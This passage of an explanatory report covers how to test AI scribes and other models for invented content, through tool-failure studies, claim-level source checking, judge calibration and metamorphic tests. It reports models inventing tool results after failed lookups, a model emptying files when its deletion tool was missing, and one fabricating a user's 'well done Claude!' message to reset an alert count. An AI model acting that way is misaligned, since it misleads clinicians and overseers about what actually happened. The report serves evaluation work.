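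The dishonest rate was 10.2% with a neutral prompt that included nothing about the tool's value. In three other models, fabrications were more common with the typical prompt than with the neutral one, by 17.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 6.2 for gpt-oss-120b.

Developers often build such systems with ready-made frameworks that supply their own prompts. Sethi and colleagues found that none of nine such frameworks told the model what to do when a tool fails. In tests of three of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the dishonest rate was 12.1% with smolagents, 13.4% with LlamaIndex and 24.7% with CrewAI, although the test procedure for the last two differed slightly.

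### Naming failure as an allowed answer

The most effective remedy was an instruction to begin each reply with either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Replies improved on 92 of the 688 requests and got worse on one. Telling the model to verify the result, without naming a failure state, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. The rate fell to 4.5% when an instruction to verify the tool's value replaced the instruction to use it.

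The researchers think the other prompts did worse because they ask for an answer and offer no approved alternative. This is plausible, and it fits NASA's advice to specify the response to an undesired event. But the successful instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. That list closely matches the failures in the test, so it may account for some of the improvement.

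The test also contains no successful lookups, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would get a perfect score. A clinic that adopts the instruction should run the same requests with valid results and check that the values still appear in the notes.

The status line makes checking easier because a program can read it. Depending on the test, between 99.7% and 99.9% of replies marked "FAILED" were honest reports. Of the replies that left out the line, 46% to 49% contained fabrications, so a program could hold these back for review. The line doesn't guarantee that the rest of the reply is accurate, since some replies correctly reported a failure and then gave a false reason for it.

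Because the model handled announced errors well, Sethi and colleagues also suggest converting hidden failures into announced ones before the model sees them. For the scribe, ordinary software could check that a kidney result contains a number, a unit and a recent date, and return an error if it doesn't. The researchers have not yet tested this.

A model can also invent results when the tool itself is missing. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026), in *AgentAM*, built an assistant for metal 3D printing that uses software tools to predict how the metal will melt. It runs on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. When they removed the tools but kept the assistant's instructions, it invented tool calls or results in 80% of 725 runs. With instructions that gave only its role, it made unsupported predictions for 90% of the requests that called for a prediction.

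They also wrote a filter that needs no judgement about wording. If no tool has returned a usable result, it blocks any reply that contains text formatted as a tool call or a measurement that only the tools could have supplied. It blocked every invented tool call and none of 29 legitimate replies, but it missed many of the unsupported answers under the neutral instructions. A scribe could similarly block any kidney value after a failed lookup, unless somebody said the value in the recording.

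### Anthropic's tests of missing inputs

Anthropic has tested how Claude Mythos Preview responds when tools or files are missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's pre-release report on the model, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as running code or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders, as when a program sends "Summarise this letter: [LETTER]". According to the summary, 84.8% of replies contained nothing made up. At that rate, 76 of 500 replies would contain something made up. Anthropic has since released newer models.

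A model without the right tool may also find a workaround. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a training task that involved deleting files, but the deletion tool was missing by mistake. The model emptied the files instead. The result was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore implied restrictions. A test for missing tools therefore has to check the model's actions as well as its written output.

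Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, which the company has since superseded. In one test, a model sets up a scenario and plays the user, and another scores the conversation for dozens of behaviours. These include "input hallucination", which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or earlier user messages. Over about 4,100 such sessions, Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than earlier Claude models.

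A clinic can't use this result to estimate how often the model invents a missing file. The judge scores nearly every conversation for every behaviour, including conversations that involved no file, so the average depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The same limit applies to the scores for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic (2026) reports that it did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on seven of eight misleading behaviours. Input hallucination is probably one of the seven, since the only exception was evasiveness on sensitive topics.

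Simulated sessions can also miss rare failures that turn up in real use. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model had to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model made up a message, "well done Claude!", from a user whose name it had also invented, and reset the count. Anthropic found erratic behaviour of this general kind in fewer than 0.001% of the replies it monitored. But in this task the model was supposed to watch for human responses, so inventing one could have hidden that nobody was answering the alerts.

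## Checking an output against its source

A tester knows in advance what the scribe should return for a silent recording or a failed upload, but an ordinary consultation has no single correct note, so a person or a program has to compare the note with the recording. The usual procedure is to split the note into claims, find the parts of the source relevant to each claim, decide whether they support it, and combine the results into one verdict for the whole note.

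### Four sentences, six claims

Suppose the scribe writes this after the knee consultation:

Left knee pain for two weeks, since she started running. An anti-inflammatory helps. Mild swelling on examination. No known drug allergies.

The first sentence contains three claims, because the scribe could get the place, duration or onset wrong independently. Each of the other sentences contains one claim.

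| Claim | Relevant part of the recording | Relation of source to claim |
|---|---|---|
| The pain is in the left knee | The patient describes her left knee | Entails it |
| It has lasted two weeks | She mentions two weeks | Entails it |
| It began when she started running | She links the two | Entails it |
| An anti-inflammatory helps | She says ibuprofen helps | Entails it only if one knows that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory |
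| The knee is mildly swollen | The doctor remarks that there is no swelling | Contradicts it |
| She has no known drug allergies | None | Silent |

A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever everything in the source is true. It contradicts a claim if it entails that the claim is false. If it does neither, it is silent on the claim.

The source requirement forbids any unsupported content, so a note's score is the minimum of its claims' scores (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported). This note scores 0 and fails. The mean of its claims' scores would be 67% if the checker accepts the claim about the anti-inflammatory and 50% if not. The mean is useful for comparing two bad notes, but it doesn't determine whether a note breaks the requirement.

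Mistakes can enter at every step. Carelessly splitting a note into claims can turn "diabetes in the patient's mother" into "there is diabetes". The verdict "silent" applies to the whole recording, so a program that looks only at the few best-matching passages can miss the one that supports the claim. If the checker works from the scribe's own transcript, anything the speech recogniser invented, such as "no allergies", will appear to support the same false statement in the note. The clinic's example requirement therefore has its checkers work from the recording.

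### What "supported" means

It isn't obvious how to judge the claim about the anti-inflammatory. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts such cases in a separate class. Let D be the source document, E the facts about the world outside it, and s a sentence in the output. D ⊨ s means that D entails s, and ¬s is the negation of s. The examples below come from the knee consultation.

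| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | "Ibuprofen helps." |
| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but not explicitly | "She has taken ibuprofen." |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do | "An anti-inflammatory helps." |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | "The knee is swollen." |
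| Fabricated | D entails neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together do not entail s | "No known drug allergies." |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D put s in different classes | "Left knee pain after running for two weeks." |

The last example could mean that the pain followed a fortnight of running, which contradicts the patient, or that it has lasted a fortnight.

Ding and colleagues applied these classes to 2,044 sentences from 412 machine-written summaries. They found 61% explicitly supported, 13% implicitly supported, 15% contradicting or fabricated, 9% out-dependent and under 1% ambiguous. Most of the rest stated no facts. For GPT-5, since superseded, about 6% of sentences were contradicting or fabricated, while 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. GPT-5's error rate therefore depended more on whether out-dependent and ambiguous sentences counted as errors than on its clear errors.

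People often don't notice that they are using outside knowledge. In an earlier benchmark, every annotator accepted a sentence that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014, although the passage mentioned only the prize's 46th year. Two graduate students labelled the new data, with the second reviewing each label. They looked again wherever any of five language models disagreed. This procedure probably removed many mistakes, but it can't show how often two people working separately would agree. When Bergman and colleagues asked ten clinicians whether flagged errors in clinical notes were genuine, their agreement scored only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

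The definitions reduce disputes but don't end them. Knowledge of language doesn't count as outside knowledge, so "a fortnight" for "two weeks" is explicitly supported. "Hypertension" for "my blood pressure runs high" is also explicitly supported if it is only the medical word for the same thing, but not if it is a diagnosis that requires repeated measurements. The clinic has to decide which it is in the "permitted inference" field of its requirement, and that decision can matter a lot. Vachhani and colleagues, a vendor's research team, found that counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of flagged content in the same notes from 35.2% to 9.1%.

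### Unsupported content can be true

The patient with the sore knee may well have no allergies, but a note that says so still breaks the source requirement, because a later reader will take it as evidence that somebody asked. A note can also be false but fully supported, as when a patient misremembers a test result and the scribe writes down what she said.

A checker that draws on general medical knowledge or the patient's record may pass an invented statement because it happens to be true, or flag one that matches the source because the patient was wrong. Checking for truth is worthwhile, but it is a separate test with a different source.

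Sometimes a recording can't show whether an invented detail is true. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but a commercial AI scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that such an entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The patient might have been allergic, but the recording gave the scribe no basis for the entry.

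### Why people pass notes with one bad sentence

Reviewers often give one verdict for a whole text. In theory, they apply the minimum rule, under which a single unsupported sentence fails the summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether reviewers do this. They used four collections of summaries in which people had already judged each summary as a whole, and had five language models judge every sentence. The researchers compared the human verdicts with the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence scores.

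In two of the collections, the human verdicts correlated more strongly with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. In the largest, with 20,000 summaries, the correlations for the biggest model were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. In the other two collections, the mean had the stronger correlation for only three of the five models.

Unreliable models would produce the same pattern even if people followed the rule, because one false alarm by a model turns the minimum to 0 but barely moves the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often the models could err per sentence before this became a problem. They then checked 492 sentences by hand and found every model accurate enough to rule out this explanation.

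More direct evidence comes from 78 sentences that all five models flagged in summaries people had accepted. An annotator reviewed these sentences and found 61 of them unsupported. Summaries with such sentences made up between 2% and 40% of the accepted ones, depending on the collection, so the bias varies widely. People also showed this bias when judging single sentences, accepting some that contained an unsupported part.

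A clinic can avoid much of this by asking its reviewers for a verdict on each claim and calculating the note's verdict from those. This takes longer, which is presumably why many benchmarks don't do it.

### A census of three commercial scribes

In the summer of 2026, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American encounters, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product produced two notes for nearly every consultation, which brought the total to 565 notes.

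Language models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 read every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of failure in each of 11 readings and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every one of these, using the full note and transcript, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. That left 618 verified findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors once repeats are merged.

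Of the notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified failure. The products had no patient records to draw on, unlike many scribes in clinics. The rate was 24.8% excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a record might have prevented.

Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where nobody could have examined the patient. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note contained an examination section describing the rash. The researchers found such notes for ten consultations, but they couldn't calculate a rate because they don't know how many of the 142 consultations were by telephone. Another note halved a dose of paracetamol. One named a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, because the real name was inaudible.

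In another consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded the thumb splint as applied. This error is hard for an automatic checker to catch, because a search for "thumb splint" finds a passage that seems to support the note.

Some failures don't break the source requirement. Additions made up 29.3% of the findings and wrong details 33.5%, but 23.1% were omissions and 7.4% were irrelevant or misplaced text. The 31.3% is therefore the share of notes with any serious documentation failure, and the share with unsupported content must be somewhat lower.

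Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which items the models had verified. A physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The clinicians also judged as genuine all 13 sampled candidates that the models had rated important but then rejected, so they accepted 45 of 46 items in total. Either nearly everything on the list was a real failure, or clinicians tend to agree when asked to confirm an error. The researchers, who work for a company that builds evaluation tools, acknowledge that this design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

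### From 28% to 97% of the same notes

The clinicians readily accepted candidate errors that the models had rejected, which suggests that the models had applied a strict standard. To measure the effect of this strictness, Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction and had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with their 1,295 candidate errors.

The original, strict instruction required the reviewer to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible. Valid grounds were paraphrase, documentation conventions, justified inference, clinically immaterial discrepancies and uncertainty. The lenient instruction had the reviewer keep anything a reasonable colleague would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

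| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with a verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 for disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The strict instruction raised the share of verified candidates from 9.3% to 79.0%. Changing the model while keeping that instruction had a smaller effect, though it doubled the share of notes with a failure. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference.

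The checker's results still have some value, because the lenient review kept all 134 candidates that the panel had verified and added 889 others. This suggests that the two instructions set different thresholds on much the same scale. They also apply different criteria. The verified share for text under the wrong heading rose from 4.3% to 88.5%, because misplaced text is worth fixing but easy to excuse.

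Neither instruction matches the clinic's source requirement. The strict one doesn't count immaterial inventions as errors, but the requirement forbids them if they concern symptoms or treatment. The lenient one counts omissions and layout, which the requirement doesn't mention. A clinic that buys a scribe because of its published error rate should ask for the exact instruction used to measure that rate, and preferably rerun the check with its own instruction.

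### Why 1.47% and 31.3% are not rivals

The 1.47% hallucination rate from the discussion of long notes looks far more reassuring than the census. It comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which 50 doctors compared 450 notes with their transcripts, sentence by sentence. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled any differences. The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences and rated 84 of these as major, meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

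The two rates aren't directly comparable because one is per sentence and the other is per note. If every hallucinated sentence was in a different note, 42% of the notes had one, but if the sentences clustered, a few notes could contain them all. The note-level rate could therefore be well below the census's rate or well above it.

The two studies also counted different things and tested different systems. The 1.47% covers only hallucinations; Asgari and colleagues reported omissions separately, as 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. All 450 notes came from GPT-4, an old model, under 18 arrangements of prompts and processing steps, so the 1.47% is an average over good and bad designs. One design, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, against 4 for a design with a carefully structured prompt. The researchers all worked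 for Tortus AI and started from the prompts in its product.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems, but how much will be unclear until the studies count hallucinations in the same unit and judge them by the same standard.

### How well automatic checkers do

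Doctors can't reread every note, so developers increasingly use a language model to judge them. Ding and colleagues compared several checkers on the sentences they had labelled, leaving out the out-dependent and ambiguous ones. The best in 2025, GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages, caught 72% of the unsupported sentences, and 75% of its flags were right. MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained for this task, caught 26%, and 55% of its flags were right.

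GPT-5 had some advantages in this test. The annotators revisited their labels after five models, including GPT-5, disagreed with them, and the web pages were ones the annotators had collected. Newer models probably do better, but a checker that works well on single sentences can still work poorly on whole notes. The published scores imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 5% of supported sentences. If it had the same error rate on clinical notes and the errors were independent, it would flag roughly three-quarters of flawless notes of 29 sentences, the average length in the study by Asgari and colleagues.

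FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, uses model judges to score how faithfully other models answer from a supplied document. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, describes the procedure in two steps. A response must first address the request, which stops a model from scoring well with a minimal answer. Three model judges then each assess whether the document supports the response. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., December 2025) reported scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded.

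A score of 74.2% measures the model that wrote the answers, not how often the judges were wrong. Cheng and colleagues did compare their judge with people on a related benchmark with questions about images. The judge found 78.3% of the contradictions, but only 63.4% of its flags were correct.

Results are better on tasks closer to the scribe's. Chung and colleagues (2026) gave an AI checker the patient's record, and its best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated summaries of hospital stays. However, if most of those statements were sound, a checker that approved everything would also have scored well.

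Judges are much worse at noticing what is missing from a note than what has been added or changed. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion study to their census, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. They tested whether eight judge designs rated the flawed note lower than its twin, where a score of 0.5 is chance. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Unlike an invented allergy, a missing one leaves the judge no text to look up.

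The remedy that worked was to reverse the task by listing the facts in the transcript, then checking whether each appears in the note. Even so, one version caught only 24.6% of the notes with omissions while flagging 2.7% of clean ones, and another caught 36.9% while flagging 6.2%. This matters for the paired positive test because a clinic that relies on a single general-purpose judge could approve a scribe that invents nothing only because it leaves out half the consultation.

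A clinic also cannot check the scribe's note simply by comparing it with one that a doctor wrote. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. The audit's standard may have contributed to that 100% rate, but such notes clearly cannot be assumed to be correct.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

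A tester can measure any checker's sensitivity, which is the share of bad notes it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of clean notes it passes. Suppose a scribe's true violation rate is 1%, and the checker has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Of 10,000 notes, 100 are bad, and the checker flags 90 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 clean notes, which is 297.

flagged = 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0387, or 3.87%

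false flags ÷ all flags = 297 ÷ 387 ≈ 77%

The scribe exactly meets the clinic's limit of 1%, but the checker's raw result is almost 4%, so a clinic that didn't correct for the checker's errors would reject the scribe.

To correct the estimate, let q be the share flagged, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and π the true rate. The first equation above then becomes q = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp), and solving for π gives

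π = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In this example, the true rate is (0.0387 − 0.03) ÷ 0.87 = 0.01. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

At low violation rates, the corrected rate depends almost entirely on the checker's specificity. If the specificity were 97.5%, the same 3.87% flag rate would mean a true rate of 1.6%. If it were 96%, the formula would give a negative number, because false alarms alone could account for all the flags. Suppose the clinic had measured specificity on 200 clean notes and seen six false alarms. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 1.4% to 6.4%, and the scribe's true rate could be anything from zero to 2.8%. Running the checker on more of the scribe's notes would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate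 of the checker's specificity.

A more dependable method is to have clinicians compare every flagged note with the recording, along with a random sample of the notes that the checker passed. In the example they would confirm 90 of the 387 flags. The 9,613 unflagged notes contain the other ten bad ones, about one in 1,000, so a sample of a few hundred would probably include none. The estimated violation rate is then

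π = share flagged × share of flags confirmed + share unflagged × share of unflagged sample found bad

This removes the need to know the checker's sensitivity and specificity, but the clinicians become the final checker, so their own errors still affect the result. Reviewing only the flagged notes would take much less work, but the estimate would leave out the bad notes that the checker missed. It would be 0.9% here, which is close, but 0.5% with a checker that missed half of the bad notes, and the clinicians couldn't detect the difference from the flagged notes alone.

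Error rates measured on one set of notes may not hold for another. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. Fox and colleagues also found that none of the flagging thresholds they set on their benchmark carried over to the commercial scribes' notes. The clinic therefore has to measure its checker on notes from the scribe it is testing, and measure it again when the vendor changes the scribe or anyone changes the judge's model or instructions.

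## Metamorphic testing: comparing outputs on related inputs

Someone who checks an AI scribe's note against its recording has to judge every claim, and when the scribe rarely errs, the checker can make more mistakes than the scribe. Metamorphic testing requires less judgement. The tester changes a recording in a known way, runs the scribe on both versions and checks whether the two notes are related as they should be. If the tester cuts out the only mention of ibuprofen, for example, the new note must not mention ibuprofen. The tester can check this without knowing what else a good note would contain.

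### Relations in place of right answers

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers usually make no further use of a test that has passed. They proposed building new tests from it, on the assumption that the program still contains errors. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily tell whether the reported route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the route passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must also add up to the total. Extra queries of this kind expose a fault in one line of the example program without anyone working out the true distance.

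The sine function gives a simpler example, because sin(π − x) = sin(x) for every x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can run a sine program on 1 and on π − 1, which is about 2.1416. If the results differ by more than a rounding error, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, both may still be wrong, since a program that returns 0 for every number also satisfies the relation.

For a program f and two or more inputs, a metamorphic relation usually has this form:

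Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in the relation Rₒ. For the sine function, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). Testers call the starting input the source input and any input they make from it a follow-up input. ("Source" has a different meaning here than in "source requirement". For the scribe, the two inputs are simply the original recording and the changed one.)

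*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, uses a wider definition, in which a relation can involve all the inputs and outputs together. The tester may therefore look at the first output before deciding what to change. A tester must do this to pick a claim from a note and then remove its support from the recording.

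### Requirements that compare several runs

Alpern and Schneider's safety properties apply to one run at a time. A metamorphic relation compares two runs, and it can fail even when neither looks wrong on its own. Checking secrecy also requires two runs, because a program leaks information if its public output changes when only a secret password changes.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements on the set of all runs a system can produce. Such a requirement is k-safety if every violation can be proved with at most k runs. The source requirement is 1-safety, because one bad note proves a violation. The requirement that the program's answers for x and π − x agree is 2-safety. A limit on the violation rate is not k-safety for any k, because a scribe that meets the limit could still produce any number of bad notes in a row by chance.

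Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, uses k-safety to write metamorphic relations for machine-learning models in a specification language called NOMOS. Each specification has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. A program then generates inputs that meet the precondition and reports any whose outputs break the postcondition. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022), which introduced NOMOS, describes it as the first high-level language for general hyperproperties of models.

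*Automatically Testing Functional Properties of Code Translation Models* (2023) extends NOMOS to models that translate programs between languages, with 62 properties. One 1-safety property requires a C++ translation to have as many conditional statements as the Java original. For a 2-safety property, the tester adds a conditional that doesn't change the original program's behavior, then compares the two translations. Such properties are much easier to check than ones that depend on counting the claims in a clinical note, because a program can count conditionals exactly.

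### Three relations for the scribe

C(y) is the set of claims in a note y, x₁ is the original recording, and x₂ is the changed recording. Three relations cover most of the source requirement and the empty-input requirement.

**Deletion:** if x₂ is x₁ without any passage that supports the claim c, then c ∉ C(f(x₂)).

Under the **substitution** relation, if x₂ is x₁ with every occurrence of a name or dose *a* replaced by *b*, then C(f(x₂)) contains the claim about *b* and not the one about *a*.

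**Padding:** if x₂ is x₁ with added silence or irrelevant talk, then C(f(x₂)) ⊆ C(f(x₁)).

The symbol ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". The table applies the relations to the knee consultation.

| Relation | Change to the recording | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the patient's remark that ibuprofen helps | "Relieved by ibuprofen" |
| Substitution | The patient says "naproxen" instead of "ibuprofen" | "Relieved by ibuprofen" |
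| Padding | Add two minutes of talk about the doctor's diabetic dog | "History of diabetes" |

The deletion and substitution tests create a recording for which the tester knows part of the right answer, which is that ibuprofen must not appear in the note. A new note that mentions ibuprofen breaks the source requirement, whatever the original note contained. The tester uses the original run only to choose a claim to test.

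Detecting padding requires comparing both notes. If a claim appears only in the new note, the scribe may have invented it, or may have left a true detail out of the first note. The tester can find out which by checking only the new claims against the recording, which takes much less work than checking the whole note.

To test the empty-input requirement, the tester can pad a silent recording with more silence. The correct output is still nothing, or the fixed message. The tester can also delete all the speech from a consultation, which makes it a null input, so the same requirement applies. Barański and colleagues in effect ran a padding test when they added other sounds to speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

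A scribe that always returns a blank page passes the padding test and leaves no claims to delete for the deletion test. Only the substitution test catches it, because the new note has to mention naproxen, so substitution includes its own paired positive test. For padding and deletion, testers should also report how many claims the original notes contained.

### Deleting the allergy question

Suppose in a longer version of the knee consultation, the doctor asks whether the patient is allergic to any medicines and she says she isn't. The scribe correctly writes "No known drug allergies." The tester then removes the question and the answer. To meet the clinic's example requirement, the new note should say "Not discussed" under allergies.

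If the new note still says "No known drug allergies", the scribe has filled in the claim from background knowledge. The original note is then weaker evidence that the scribe is reliable. Its allergy statement was true and the recording supported it, so an ordinary check would have passed it, but the scribe would have written it without that support. This is dangerous because the scribe could write the same statement about a later patient whose doctor forgot to ask about allergies.

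The table shows how several deletions might turn out.

| Removed from the recording | New note | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The remark about ibuprofen | Mentions no medicine | Pass |
| The allergy question and answer | "Allergies: Not discussed" | Pass |
| The allergy question and answer | "No known drug allergies" | Violation |
| The doctor's advice | "Rest from running, return if no better" | Violation. This is common advice for a sore knee. |
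| The patient's "no" to "Any falls?", but not the doctor's "Good" | "No falls" | Unclear, because "Good" may count as support |
| One of two mentions of the left knee | "Left knee pain" | No violation. The tester missed a supporting passage. |

The last two rows show the main difficulty, which is removing all the support for a claim while leaving the rest of the conversation intact. Cutting a whole exchange is usually safer than cutting a single answer.

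A tester can make the cut in the transcript or in the audio. Editing the transcript is easy but tests only the step from transcript to note. Editing the audio also tests the speech recogniser, but an abrupt cut may cause errors of its own. Actors can record both versions from a script, which avoids the cut but introduces small differences in the sound. A clinic could edit transcripts for most tests and record a smaller set with actors.

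### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues ran the largest study of metamorphic testing in the field, examining how well such relations work on language models in general. They reviewed 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations. They implemented 36 of these for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related. They then ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which newer models have since replaced.

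The relations failed in 18% of tests on average. Three of the researchers inspected more than 900 of these failures and judged 62% to be real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The researchers also had correct answers for the original inputs, so they could compare the relations with ordinary labelled tests. The table gives approximate shares of all tests, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

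| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation failed | 11% | 10% |

In 11% of tests, the relation failed although the original answer was right, so a labelled test of that answer would have missed the problem. These cases made up about half of all violations, although some were false alarms. The relations flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers (10 of 37 percentage points). In the rest, the model was probably wrong in a similar way both times. Some answers counted as wrong were acceptable, because two people or things can be related in more than one way.

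Most of the catalogue is not designed to detect added content. About 125 of the 191 relations require equivalent outputs when, for example, the input is paraphrased or contains a spelling mistake. A scribe that adds the same allergy statement to both notes satisfies all of these relations. If the statement appears in only one note, an equivalence relation should fail, but it would also fail if one note left out a harmless detail.

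In practice, it might not fail at all. Cho and colleagues used a program to score how similar two pieces of free text were, and treated pairs that scored above 0.8 as equivalent. Two long notes that differ by one short sentence could easily score above that.

Many other relations require only that the output change in some way. The four relations closest to the scribe's deletion relation are for programs that find names in text. If the tester removes a sentence or paragraph, the names the program found there must disappear from its output, and the others must stay.

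Equivalence can still expose unsupported content that appears in only one run. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the software behind the study, gives an example with GPT-4o. The model was asked which geological features glaciers form, and had to answer from a passage alone or write "unknown". The passage said that glaciers form in an area called a cirque. The model correctly wrote "unknown", but answered "cirque" when the program added random spaces to the text.

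### Altered letters on a page

Optical character recognition (OCR) makes substitution tests easy, because a program can change the text and render the page again. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on an OCR model, introduces CHAOS-Bench, a test of this kind. It changes one letter in each of two or three words per page of an academic paper, making the words meaningless, and measures the share of these words that the model copies exactly. HunyuanOCR-1.5 copied 14.15% of them, and five other OCR models copied between 3.02% and 6.33%.

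These scores are very low, but they don't show why a model missed a word. The model may have corrected the word, misread it or skipped the whole paragraph.

Lee, Ak and colleagues separated these causes in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026). They rendered 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters by shuffling the letters inside words, replacing them at random or swapping them for similar-looking ones. They also ran each system on the unaltered pages to subtract the errors it made anyway.

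Altering the English pages raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for two traditional OCR programs, which recognise characters without a large language model. The rate rose by up to 3.42 points for OCR models built on language models and by up to 6.90 points for general-purpose models. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general-purpose models, with an increase of at most 0.23 points.

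The researchers then checked how many of the errors on shuffled words restored the original word. None did for the traditional programs and Gemini 3 Flash, but 27.35% did for Qwen3.5-4B and 58.63% did for olmOCR 2, whose developers had to fix its tendency to invent text on blank pages. Errors also spread to unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B made up to 7.3 times as many errors on those words as on the same text without alterations, so a tester should compare the whole page and not only the changed words.

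The same model looks very different on the two tests. MinerU2.5-Pro copied only 6.33% of the altered words in CHAOS-Bench. In the test with similar-looking letters, its error rate rose by only 0.84 points, although 7.7% of the words were altered and losing them all would have raised it by nearly eight points.

The size of the change may be part of the explanation. CHAOS-Bench changes one letter per word, while Lee and colleagues' figures imply about four per affected word in the test with similar-looking letters. When they examined Qwen3-VL-4B layer by layer, they found that it restored a word only if the altered word's internal representation stayed close to the original's. A word with one wrong letter probably stays closer than a word with four.

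A clinic that scans referral letters should therefore test with small changes that produce real words and plausible doses, such as changing 15 mg to 50 mg. CHAOS-Bench excludes any change that produces a dictionary word, so it wouldn't include changing "hypertension" to "hypotension", a far more dangerous error than a meaningless word.

### Words cut from a recording

A speech recogniser can also restore words a tester has removed from a recording. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six systems, including Whisper, on 8,927 recordings of talks, meetings and audiobooks. They replaced one word or short phrase in each recording with silence, and repeated the test with noise and music.

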